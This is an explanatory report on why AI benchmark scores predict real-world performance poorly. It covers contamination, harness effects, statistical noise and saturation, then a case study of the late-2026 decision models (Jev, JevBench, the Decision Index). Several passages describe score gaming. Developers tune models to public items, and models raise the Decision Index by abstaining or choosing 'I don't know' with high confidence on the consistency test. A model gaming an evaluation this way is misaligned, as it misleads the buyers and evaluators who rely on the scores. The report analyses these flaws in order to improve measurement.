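# Why benchmark scores may not predict how new kinds of AI model perform in real use

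## How a test suite for a new kind of AI model is built

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A test suite combines several benchmarks, usually into one weighted score. Every model gets the same tasks, a person or a program marks the answers, and the scores determine the models' ranking. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to decide what to try. Regulators use them too. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues note in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators of a model's systemic risk, and a high-risk label brings the developer many more obligations.

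People who read benchmark scores want to know how a model will perform in real use, which the scores measure only indirectly. With an older kind of model, they can compare past scores with past results. They have little information beyond the scores when the kind of model is new, as with the decision models of autumn 2026. These models pick from options fixed in advance and give each a probability, without writing text.

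Building a test suite takes seven steps. The builder names an ability, writes or borrows test items, decides which answers count as correct, chooses a harness and a grader, chooses a metric, combines the parts into one weighted score and publishes a ranking. Any of these steps can make the score a less reliable predictor of performance in real use.

### The ability and the items

A test builder can measure some abilities directly, for example by counting how many exercises in a linear algebra textbook a model gets right. Nobody can observe "reasoning" directly, so the builder has to choose tasks to stand for it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is much stronger evidence that the model can solve textbook algebra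 than that it reasons like a human expert, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems barely test. The further a claim goes beyond the tasks tested, the more evidence it needs.

Company score tables often omit that evidence. In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel discusses GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87% on it, under the label "graduate-level reasoning". From this score, one reader may conclude that the model can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high-school homework. The score supports the homework claim far better.

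Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts a later outcome outside the test. A test can have good construct validity and still predict poorly. For example, even a perfect arithmetic test does little to predict who will keep a firm's accounts well, because most of that job is chasing missing invoices and noticing odd ones.

The builders next assemble the items, which are the individual questions or tasks. They write them by hand, take them from exams and older benchmarks, or have a language model generate them. The items are a sample of everything the ability covers, so if they overrepresent one part of it, the score will too. When *BenchBrowser* (2026), a search tool that covers more than 20 benchmarks, gathered items for the use "writing programming functions", most were in Python, and the models' ranking changed from one subset of items to another. A company that programs in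 another language learns little from such a score.

Borrowed items also bring a risk of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text, so a published question can end up there by accident. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, describes a case from 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that the programming contest site Codeforces had added before 5 September 2021, but it solved none of those added later. Real users bring new problems, so the score on the old ones was a poor guide to how well the model would work for them.

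Builders usually keep a held-out set of test items from developers so that nobody can tune a model to them. In July, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, announced a programme that tests volunteers' models on unseen data in a closed environment. Secrecy protects only against leaks, so a secret set of Python exercises still tests only how well a model does Python exercises.

### Answers, harness and grader

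Deciding which answers are correct is easy in arithmetic but hard in almost every other subject. In their review, Eriksson and colleagues describe four benchmarks for fairness in language models whose builders left terms like "stereotype" and "offensive language" undefined, so it was unclear what counted as a right answer. A benchmark can mislead even when its answers are correct. The review also describes an image model that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy, but had learned to spot the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Doctors need the diagnosis before they insert the drain, and when researchers removed the images with drains, the model's performance fell by over 20%.

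The harness is the software, prompts, tools and limits with which a model runs during a test. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks independently, reports results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks for AI agents. Switching the software around the model changed the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The company that hosts the model can also affect the score, because some hosts cut answers short or return errors. Epoch AI found hosts noticeably worse at serving newer models, which are the ones evaluators most want to test quickly. A score therefore describes a model together with its harness, and may not apply when a buyer runs the model in other software.

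Evaluators also adjust prompts and settings until a model does its best. Doing this on the items used for the final score inflates that score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, ranks this among the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it recommends making adjustments on 70–80% of the items and reporting results only on the remaining 20–30%, kept unseen until then.

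A program, a language model or a person then decides whether each answer is correct. A program that looks for an exact match rejects a correct answer in the wrong format, a language model's grades need checking against human grades, and any faulty grader can give credit for work that the model being tested never did. The same guide warns that once builders decide to automate grading, they drift towards testing abilities that a machine can grade easily and away from the ones they cared about.

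### From marks to a ranking

The metric combines the marks for individual tasks into a single score. Mean accuracy describes the typical case, so someone worried about rare disasters needs a measure of the worst case instead. Coding benchmarks often use "pass@k", which counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. Under pass@10, a model that succeeds once in ten attempts gets full credit for the task, even though a customer who asks once will usually get a failure.

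The weights given to each category in a test suite can decide which model ranks first. Suppose model A scores 90 on programming and 60 on customer service, while model B scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, A leads by 75 to 72.5. If customer service counts for 60% of the total, B leads by 73 to 72. Neither weighting is wrong, but a company that wants a model for its help desk would learn more from the customer service scores than from either total.

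Models in a published ranking often differ by so little that their order could be due to chance. For a score *s* on *n* questions, the standard error is roughly √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, has 198 questions, so a score of 77% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If their results are independent, two models near that level must differ by about 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Epoch AI found that one model's average on this test ranged from 74% to 80% as prompts and settings changed, and could not distinguish the differences from chance.

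Over time, a benchmark may become saturated, meaning that the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the gap between the best and fifth-best models is within the statistical noise and scores are close to the highest anyone has observed. The order of the top models on such a benchmark will therefore mostly reflect chance. The paper found saturation in 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks, more often in older ones. Keeping the test set private made little difference, but this finding is weak because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had a private test set.

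### How carefully builders work

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark builders handle these steps. The review began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark. For every article, an expert filled in a questionnaire on what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its metric and the claims its authors made.

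| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Definition of the ability | 78.2% |
| Items from existing benchmarks, at least in part | 42.6% |
| Items from human exams and other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Items generated by a language model | 31.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Exact-match scoring, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Language model as grader, at least in part | 17.1% |
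| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |

Of the definitions counted in the first row, 47.8% concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness", so only about two benchmarks in five have a widely agreed definition. The figures on borrowing matter because borrowed items were written for other purposes. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle large numbers.

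Their eight recommendations follow the same order as the steps above. Builders should define the ability and keep unrelated skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score. They should choose items that represent the whole range of tasks, and disclose any reused material and its weaknesses. They should also test for contamination and maintain a held-out set, report statistical uncertainty, study the errors models make, and argue explicitly for the validity of the result. They illustrated these recommendations with GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, which they judged generally valid for grade-school mathematics and less clearly so for "logical reasoning". They also noted that models did significantly worse on a fresh set of similar questions, probably because of contamination.

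The decimals in the table deserve little weight because when two experts coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A bigger limitation for new kinds of model is that the review covers only peer-reviewed conference papers. It leaves out tests that companies release on their own, and the first tests of a new product often appear that way.

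### The gap between a test and use

Building a test suite carefully would help, but it would not settle how models behave once people use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and performance in the real world. It gives three reasons for the gap: many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour with real users, and testers cannot foresee every way a model will fail.

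Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of the more reliable versions. Their other example is weaker. In a medical study, models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Almost any system will make some mistakes in that many conversations, so without a rate for comparison the finding cannot show that the scores were misleading.

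For rankings, one can put a number on the gap. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that a leaderboard should be judged by the correlation between the models' ranks inside the test and their ranks outside it. The standard measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 (exactly opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical orders). Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

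where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take five models:

| Model | Rank on the benchmark | Rank in use | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That is high, given that Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 existing benchmarks. Even so, a buyer who picks A, the benchmark's winner, does not get the model that is best in use. The formula gives a swap at the top the same weight as a swap at the bottom, though most buyers want only one model. It also leaves out the size of the gaps between models, so B might beat A in use by a little or a lot.

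With so few models, a high correlation can also arise by chance. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and 8 of those have a correlation of 0.8 or more with any given ranking. A benchmark unrelated to real use would therefore show a correlation that high about once in fifteen times. Akhtar and colleagues found that most benchmarks in their sample had scores for only about five to seven recent, highly capable models, and a new category may have fewer.

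### What is different about a new category

Anyone who wants to do this calculation for a new kind of model will find the column "rank in use" empty, because nobody has deployed the competing models side by side for long enough to fill it. Established fields are not much better off, although they at least have records that someone could collect. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) finds that people rarely validate benchmarks against the outcomes they supposedly represent, and Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's AI testing centre, list how well tests before release predict results afterwards as an open question. Until someone collects records of real use, a builder can only check a new benchmark against other benchmarks. Agreement between them is somewhat reassuring, but two tests that borrow the same items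 may agree because they share the same faults.

Test builders are also more tempted to borrow items when none exist for the new kind of model. Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding that more than 70% of the datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. Converting borrowed items can change the task. A builder who turns an open question into a multiple-choice one has to list the right answer, so the model no longer has to come up with it. In real use, the list may be incomplete, or every option may be bad.

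The makers of a new kind of model are usually the first people with both the motive and the access to test it. Eriksson and colleagues describe benchmarks as part of corporate marketing, and point to a conflict between evaluating a model rigorously and promoting it. Even so, Epoch AI found no significant differences between the GPQA scores that developers reported for leading models and the scores from its own runs. That is good evidence against gross inflation, but GPQA is a public test that outsiders wrote and can repeat. The maker of the first benchmark in a new category also chooses the items, the harness and the scoring weights, and can favour its own model through those choices while reporting every score accurately.

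## Decision models: how the first benchmarks were made and revised

The category of decision models dates from 14 September 2026, when TypeSafe AI released Jev. Twelve weeks later there were dozens of imitations, a public leaderboard, several comparisons by rival makers and an independent index already in its third version. There was no record of real use to check the scores against, so the benchmark builders' choices strongly influenced which model looked best.

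### What a decision model takes in and returns

A request to a decision model contains the material to judge, such as an email or a support ticket, and one or more questions with their possible answers written out. *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer from Jevals, a site that compares Jev with language models, describes three types of question. A choice question has up to 255 options. A score question places the material on an ordered scale of 2 to 10 levels. A yes-or-no question, which TypeSafe calls a "noul" after the Bernoulli distribution, returns the probability of yes.

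One request that Jevals recorded contained a ticket from a customer whose third payout that week had failed and who had to pay two contractors by Friday. Jev gave a probability of 97% that the ticket belonged with the billing team, 89% that the customer needed a reply that day, and 7% that the customer wanted a refund. When a program acts directly on these numbers, an accurate probability matters as much as the right answer. In Jevals' sample code, a ticket goes to the front of the queue if the probability of urgency is above 90%, so this one would have narrowly missed.

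The probabilities in a choice question always add up to 100%, even if every option is bad, so Jevals advises users to include "other" among the options.

A trained classifier, such as a spam filter, also returns probabilities over fixed labels, but developers have to retrain it to add a label, whereas users of a decision model only rewrite the request. Ordinary language models can also return probabilities for options listed in a request, as Li and Wagle showed in *LLM-as-Jev* (2026). They numbered the options in the prompt and, instead of letting the model write a reply, read off its probability that each number would come next. A small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, needed no extra training for this. TypeSafe keeps Jev's design secret, but other developers evidently found its behaviour easy to imitate, and more than 60 of their models soon appeared on one leaderboard.

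### TypeSafe's launch claims

TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), claimed in the launch post *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev matched existing language models on quick judgements while being about a hundred times faster and more efficient. ("System One" is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking.) Almeida said Jev would respond in 70 to 500 milliseconds, against 3 to 329 seconds for leading language models. It would cost $0.042 per million input tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) and nothing for output. Almeida also claimed that Jev's probabilities would be calibrated, that it would give similar answers to similar inputs, and that it could not hallucinate.

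The claim about hallucination means only that Jev cannot return an answer outside the user's list. If the user lists four teams for a ticket, Jev will never return a fifth, but it can still give 97% to the wrong team.

Almeida listed speed, price and the absence of malformed answers as claims that outsiders could easily verify. Anyone with access can time a call, but checking accuracy and calibration takes far more work, because someone has to collect questions with known answers, and enough of them to compare the stated probabilities with the results.

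Measured speed also depended on the setup. TypeSafe generally ran its published tests from laptops on the US West Coast, where its servers were. Jevals measured a median of 0.44 to 0.48 seconds for Jev and 0.53 to 2.21 seconds for six language models, which makes Jev at most about five times faster. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, measured 92 milliseconds per task for Jev 1.14 and 11.34 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at its maximum setting, which makes Jev more than 120 times faster. Both comparisons can be right, because a language model takes far longer when it reasons at length before answering. Jev's speed advantage therefore depends on which language model and setting a buyer would otherwise use.

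### JevBench

The leaderboard with the 60 imitations belongs to JevBench, a benchmark from a publisher named Benchmark Heaven. It has 231 public items, divided into easy, standard and hard, and further sets that the builders keep sealed. It covers accuracy, calibration, speed and cost. Li and Wagle ran several systems on the public items:

| System | All public items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, writing its answers | 94.4% | 88.3% |
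| Winnow-12B | 86.6% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Li and Wagle's method, no extra training | 81.4% | 64.9% |
| SemIf | 80.5% | 60.4% |
| reflex 4B | 79.7% | 59.5% |

SemIf and reflex 4B are other developers' decision models, and both use the same Qwen model as the system in the row above them. The gap between 81.4% and 79.7% is four questions out of 231. When Li and Wagle reran systems from the leaderboard on their own machines, their results came within four questions of the official ones, so a rerun alone could produce a gap of that size. The gap is also smaller than the standard error, which is 2.6 percentage points for a score near 81% on this many questions, so the order of these three systems is uninformative. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead is far too large to be due to chance.

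The harness affected the score more than the developers' methods did. When Li and Wagle let the untrained Qwen model reason before answering, within a fixed limit, its score rose from 81.4% to 94.8%. That puts a small model level with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the extra reasoning reduces the speed that people buy a decision model for.

Public items also influence how developers train their models. Li and Wagle first trained Qwen3.5-4B to sort messages by what the customer wants, a task from TypeSafe's early demonstrations. Its score rose by 7.7 points on Banking77, a benchmark that sorts bank customers' messages into 77 types, but fell by 6.5 points on JevBench. After studying errors on JevBench's public items, they added reasoning problems and then long documents to the training data, and the drop on JevBench shrank to 4.3 points and then to 1.3. They disclosed this, called the results exploratory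 and never used JevBench to choose settings or the final version of a model. A developer with a product to sell could do the same without disclosing it, and the sealed items are the main protection against that.

The version that scored lowest on JevBench would still have been the best choice for a bank that wanted to sort messages like those in Banking77. Its gain on Banking77 is unsurprising because the training data was similar, but buyers often have similarly narrow tasks.

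### Rival makers' own comparisons

Microsoft released a competitor, Microsoft-Decision-1, at Jev's price within a month. Smith reported in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (2026) that, according to Microsoft, the model had the highest accuracy across 36 benchmarks, on nearly 150,000 questions that the company had kept out of training. Microsoft also said that the model ran 2.5 times faster than the runner-up and about 35 times faster than GPT-6 Sol.

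With 150,000 questions, chance has little effect on the result. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about a tenth of a percentage point. The result depends instead on which 36 benchmarks Microsoft picked, how it ran its rivals' models and where the correct answers came from. Smith notes that independent validation was limited.

He also warns that when developers train or grade a decision model with a larger model's answers, the larger model's errors can carry over. If a larger model's answers serve as the answer key, the test measures agreement with that model instead of correctness. For example, if the larger model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a decision model agrees with it on 95%, the decision model scores 95% on the test. Its true accuracy could be anything from 85%, if it disagrees only where the larger model is right, to 95%, if it disagrees only where the larger model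 is wrong.

Liquid AI, another maker, built some of its own tests because its models did things that no public benchmark covered. Liquid AI's *d1.2* (2026), which announced the models d1.2 and d1.2-ultra, reports results on five new tasks, such as reading a value from a receipt and counting the objects in a photo. The company took the test items from parts of public datasets that it had held out. d1.2-ultra scored 98% on receipts and 93% on counting, where any answer within one of the true number counted as correct. For a photo of two dogs, 1, 2 and 3 would all pass.

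Liquid AI also tested its models on recordings of speech in 43 languages, but each multiple-choice question offered only three to six options. Both models scored 95% to 97% on the audio questions, which also covered everyday sounds. The test included pairs of similar languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, which made it harder than if the options had been chosen at random. A call centre that cannot narrow the possible languages down to six would still face a harder task than this.

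### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% to each of a thousand answers, about 800 of them are right. Liquid AI compared five models on 22,505 questions from 13 benchmarks and reported the calibration error, the gap between the models' probabilities and how often they were right:

| Model | Calibration error, in percentage points |
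|---|---|
| d1.2-ultra (Liquid AI) | 0.8 |
| d1.2 (Liquid AI) | 1.2 |
| Jev 1.14 (TypeSafe) | 2.7 |
| Decider v1.3 (Perplexity) | 3.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 7.2 |

The maker chose the benchmarks, and its own models came first and second. Even if the scores are accurate, the difference between 0.8 and 2.7 points would change few decisions for most users. An average over 13 benchmarks can also hide large errors on one kind of material, and calibration can change a lot with training. After Li and Wagle trained the Qwen model on customer messages, its calibration error on JevBench rose from 5.7 points to 13.4. Smith advises companies to test calibration on their own labelled data.

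Good calibration does not by itself make a model useful. Suppose two models each answer 60% of tickets correctly. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 90% to half its answers and 30% to the other half, and is right at exactly those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated, but a company that acts only on answers with confidence above 80% can automate half its tickets with B and none with A.

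The Brier score captures this difference. It is the average of (*p* − *c*)², where *p* is the probability that the model gave its chosen answer and *c* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if wrong. Lower scores are better. For an answer given at 90%, the squared term is 0.01 if the answer was right and 0.81 if wrong. Model A's Brier score is 0.24 and model B's is 0.15.

### Three versions of the Decision Index

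Artificial Analysis combined several benchmarks into a test suite for decision models, the Decision Index, and released a second version on 8 November 2026. By 16 November it had moved to version 2.1. The parts and weights were:

| Part | What it tests | v1 | v2 | v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Paperclip | Decisions and facts from documents | – | 30% | 30% |
| EvalSafe-O*NET-AA | Judgements about workplace documents | – | 15% | 15% |
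| AA-Symmetry | Same answer when the wording changes | – | 15% | 15% |
| AA-Omniscience-Decision | Knowledge, with an "I don't know" option | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| HLE-MultiChoice | Very hard questions from many disciplines | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| When2Call | Calling outside tools | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| WildGuardTest | Spotting harmful requests and replies | 25% | – | – |

Artificial Analysis said it made version 2 to better reflect real-world usefulness and to guard against gaming. It dropped WildGuardTest because it was close to saturation. AA-Paperclip added résumés, receipts, invoices and research papers, which are much closer than exam questions to what companies process. AA-Paperclip is also private, and together with AA-Omniscience-Decision it raised the share of the index based on private data from 25% to 45%.

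Smaller changes affected the option to decline to answer. AA-Omniscience-Decision had used a single wording of "I don't know", which a developer could train a model to recognise. Version 2 varies the wording among ten phrasings. HLE-MultiChoice, which takes its questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, gained an option to decline that uses the same ten phrasings.

EvalSafe-O*NET-AA, which makes up 15% of the index, is Artificial Analysis' own implementation of a benchmark that TypeSafe designed. TypeSafe is also one of the competitors, so this is a potential conflict of interest, although Jev was not among the top three models on version 2.

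In version 2.1, Artificial Analysis kept the same weights but replaced AA-Symmetry with a revised version, v1.1. The original AA-Symmetry was the part on which models that often declined had done best.

### The Decision Score

Version 2 also changed the main metric. The new Decision Score combines correctness with confidence, and every part except AA-Symmetry uses it. For each question, the score is

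50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²)

with *p* and *c* as in the Brier score. A right answer at *p* = 0.9 gets 50 × (2 − 0.01) = 99.5. A wrong answer at the same confidence gets 50 × (1 − 0.81) = 9.5. Right answers always score between 50 and 100, wrong ones between 0 and 50, and more confidence moves the score further from 50 in either direction. Over a whole benchmark, the average equals 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score).

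The formula comes from the way companies use these models. They usually act on an answer if its confidence clears a threshold, and otherwise pass the question to a person or a more capable model. The best threshold depends on how much a mistake costs, so Artificial Analysis averages the payoff over every threshold instead of choosing one. To see how this gives the formula, take a threshold *t* between 0 and 1. Let acting on a right answer earn 1 − *t*, acting on a wrong one lose *t*, and passing the question on earn nothing. With these payoffs, acting is worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right is above *t*. The model's answer goes through for every *t* below *p*, so the average payoff is

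∫₀ᵖ (*c* − *t*) d*t* = *cp* − *p*²/2

Multiplying by 100 and adding 50 gives 50 × (1 + 2*cp* − *p*²). This equals the published formula because *c* is always 0 or 1, so *c*² = *c*.

On average, a developer cannot raise a model's score on this metric by making it sound more or less confident than its accuracy warrants. If the model's true chance of being right is *a* and its stated confidence is *p*, its expected score is 50 × (1 + 2*ap* − *p*²), which is highest when *p* = *a*. The metric's weakness is that it weights every threshold equally. The difference between 30% and 40% confidence affects the score, even though it doesn't matter to a company that acts only above 95%.

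The choice of metric changed the ranking. On measures that ignore confidence, GLiDE v1.2 from Fastino Labs led Drex Max v1.1 from Nace AI by 60 to 58. On the Decision Index both rounded to 73, with Drex Max narrowly first. The effect was larger on AA-Paperclip, where Clef got 36% of documents fully right and Celeris-1.1 Decision got 24%. Clef's Brier score was 0.27 and Celeris' was 0.15, so the formula gives 50 × (1 + 0.36 − 0.27) = 54.5 for Clef and 50 × (1 + 0.24 − 0.15) = 54.5 for Celeris. A buyer who planned to check every document anyway would want Clef, but Celeris might be better for one who planned to accept confident answers unchecked.

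### How declining can raise a score

A model with zero confidence in its answer scores 50 on a question whether the answer is right or wrong, so low confidence helps on questions the model usually gets wrong. A model that answers 9% of questions correctly and always gives a confidence of 50% has an average Decision Score of 50 × (1 + 0.09 − 0.25) = 42. If the developer pushes its confidence close to zero on every question, the score rises to about 50 without any more correct answers. Giving a confidence of 9%, matching its accuracy, would raise the score only slightly further, to 50.4, so nearly all the available gain on very hard questions comes from lowering confidence. On a part with a weight of 15%, a gain of eight points adds 1.2 points to the index.

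An "I don't know" option makes this easy, because any probability the model puts on it lowers *p*. For example, Subquadratic's SubQ Snap 1.3 improved on HLE-MultiChoice by abstaining more often, according to Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026). The previous version attempted 50% of the questions and got 9% of all questions right, while Snap 1.3 attempted 22% and got 2% of all questions right.

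Those figures imply that accuracy on the attempted questions also fell, from about 18% to about 9%. If the new version had mainly declined questions it was likely to get wrong, that accuracy would have risen. So Snap 1.3 made fewer confident mistakes, which the metric rightly rewards, but did not get better at identifying the questions it could answer.

This accounts for only a small part of Snap 1.3's progress. The model's score on the whole index rose from 73 to 77. It gained 6 points on AA-Paperclip and 11 on AA-Symmetry, and given the weights of these two benchmarks, those gains contributed about 3.5 of the 4 points.

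Declining to answer had a stronger effect on AA-Symmetry in version 2. That benchmark uses 440 variations of 120 questions, made by reordering the options, swapping their labels or negating a yes-or-no question. It measures whether the model's choice and probability stay the same. Mammoth 27B, from Base Labs, had the highest score, 96. It chose the same option across variations on 99% of questions, compared with 91% for Drex Max. Artificial Analysis attributed the lead of Base Labs' models to how often they chose "I don't know", which they did with high confidence whatever the wording.

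In version 2.1, a question scores 0 if the most probable option changes between variations. Otherwise the score is 1 minus the range of that option's probability *p* across variations, after adjusting *p* for chance with (*p* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*), where *K* is the number of options. With four options and a probability that ranges from 70% to 85%, the adjusted values range from 0.6 to 0.8, and the question scores 0.8. The calculation does not use the correct answer. If "I don't know" is among the options, a model that always picks it with 99% probability gets close to full marks, while the Decision Score would give it about 50. Consistency matters because a support ticket should not go to a different team when someone reorders a menu, but a consistency score means little unless the reader also knows how often the model gave a real answer.

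A decision model seldom works alone. When a person or a stronger model can take over, the model is right to decline a hard question, and a wrong answer given with high confidence is the worst outcome because nobody checks it. The Decision Score is sound on this point, but its value to a buyer depends on what the fallback costs.

The savings from using Drex Max depend on how many tasks have to be passed on to a fallback model. Artificial Analysis put the cost of a million tasks at $102 for Drex Max and $6,240 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model that scored higher. A company that sent every task to Drex Max and passed 40% on to Claude Haiku would pay about $2,600 per million. If it had to pass on 78%, the share of HLE-MultiChoice questions that Snap 1.3 declined, it would pay about $5,000 and lose most of the saving. These figures are rough because the cost per task varies with the material.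 To estimate them, a buyer needs the abstention rate as well as the score.

### Fifteen answers or one document

AA-Paperclip carries the most weight in the index, and its scores depend heavily on whether answers are counted individually or by document. For each of its 1,500 documents, a model must make five decisions and extract ten facts. A document passes only if all 15 answers are right. Drex Max got 97% of the answers right but passed only 63% of the documents.

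Probability accounts for the difference. If each answer has a 97% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting 15 answers in a row right is 0.97¹⁵, or 63%. Claude Haiku 5.5 got 99% of answers right and passed 92% of documents, so its lead was 2 points counting answers and 29 points counting documents.

More surprisingly, Drex Max did worse at making decisions than at copying out facts, even though it is a decision model. It got all ten facts right on 88% of documents but all five decisions right on only 71%. If mistakes are independent, that is nearly 99% accuracy per fact and about 93% per decision. The gap is hard to see in the overall figure of 97% because facts make up two thirds of the questions.

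Which figure a buyer should use depends on the job. A firm that pays invoices without a human check needs every field to be right, so the 63% pass rate is closer to its experience. A recruiter who wants one yes-or-no judgement per résumé should look at the accuracy of single decisions. The benchmark's builder also chose to ask 15 questions per document. At 97% accuracy per answer, five questions would give a pass rate of 86%, and 30 would give 40%.

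The number of questions also affects the cost ranking. Drex Max charges for a document once, however many questions are asked about it, while GLiDE v1.2 charges for it again with each question. An AA-Paperclip task therefore uses about 9,000 input tokens on Drex Max and 63,000 on GLiDE. Across the index, GLiDE cost $780 per million tasks, nearly eight times as much as Drex Max, although its list price was only 33% higher. A buyer who asks one question per document would pay close to 33% more for GLiDE.

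### A lead that changed hands in weeks

On 8 November, Drex Max and GLiDE led the decision models with 73 each, and Mammoth 27B had 72. Eight days later, Liquid AI announced that d1.2-ultra was first on version 2.1 with 75, and that no model at any price scored higher. Liquid AI was very probably counting only decision models, because Claude Haiku 5.5 had scored 77 and GPT-6 Luna 76 on version 2, which differed from version 2.1 in only one part. By 7 December, Snap 1.3 led the decision models with 77, ahead of Liquid AI's newer d1.3-ultra and Base Labs' Bison 31B, both at 76.

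On the measures that ignore confidence, those three models scored 64, 64 and 63. These small gaps give a buyer little reason to prefer one model, and price or the results on a single relevant part of the benchmark would be a better guide. The rise from 73 to 77 in a month is harder to interpret. Snap 1.3 passed 69% of AA-Paperclip's private documents, up from 62% for the previous version, and a developer cannot get that result by memorising published answers. But developers can still train for the format of a test without seeing its documents, and a company can try several unreleased variants and choose to publish only the best one's results.

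## Decision models: what independent tests on real data found

Within weeks of Jev's launch, researchers outside TypeSafe had tested it on hundreds of thousands of questions with known answers. Most of them tested version 1.13, from September, so their results apply to Jev more than to the models that later led the Decision Index. They found Jev fast, cheap and often accurate, but its probabilities were less dependable, and ordinary language models could often do the same work.

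### Accuracy on public datasets

The broadest test, reported in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), covered 37 public datasets and 346,009 requests, and cost less than $10. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues wrote one request template per dataset, tried it on 20 examples from outside the evaluation data and did not change it afterwards. They sent the same requests to two open (downloadable) models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. Like Li and Wagle, they recorded the probability these models gave each option.

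Jev judged film reviews with 93% to 97% accuracy and got 99% of a set of science exam questions right. It scored higher than Qwen on 27 datasets, and 11 of those leads were too large to put down to chance. Qwen led on nine, never by a clear margin, and Gemma on none. Jev did much worse in languages with little written text to learn from. On a reading test with four options per question, it scored 97% in English and 37% in Nigerian Fulfulde. It was also poor at spotting void clauses in German consumer contracts, with an F1 of 0.20. (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and is high only if a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.)

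Political scientists already use language models to code texts, so Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, reran seven published studies with Jev, the low-cost GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B. They compared the answers with those of human coders or experts:

| Task | Measure | Jev | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of tweets, 2021 | Accuracy | 89.0% | 91.1% | 88.2% |
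| Relevance of tweets, 2023 | Accuracy | 76.2% | 84.2% | 79.6% |
| Sentiment of tweets | Correlation | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Type of terrorist attack | Accuracy | 71.5% | 70.9% | 68.0% |
| Comparing survey answers | F1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Economic position of manifestos | Correlation | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Position of speeches on coal subsidies | Correlation | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Left–right position of parties | Correlation | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
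| Democracy indicators by country | Correlation | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

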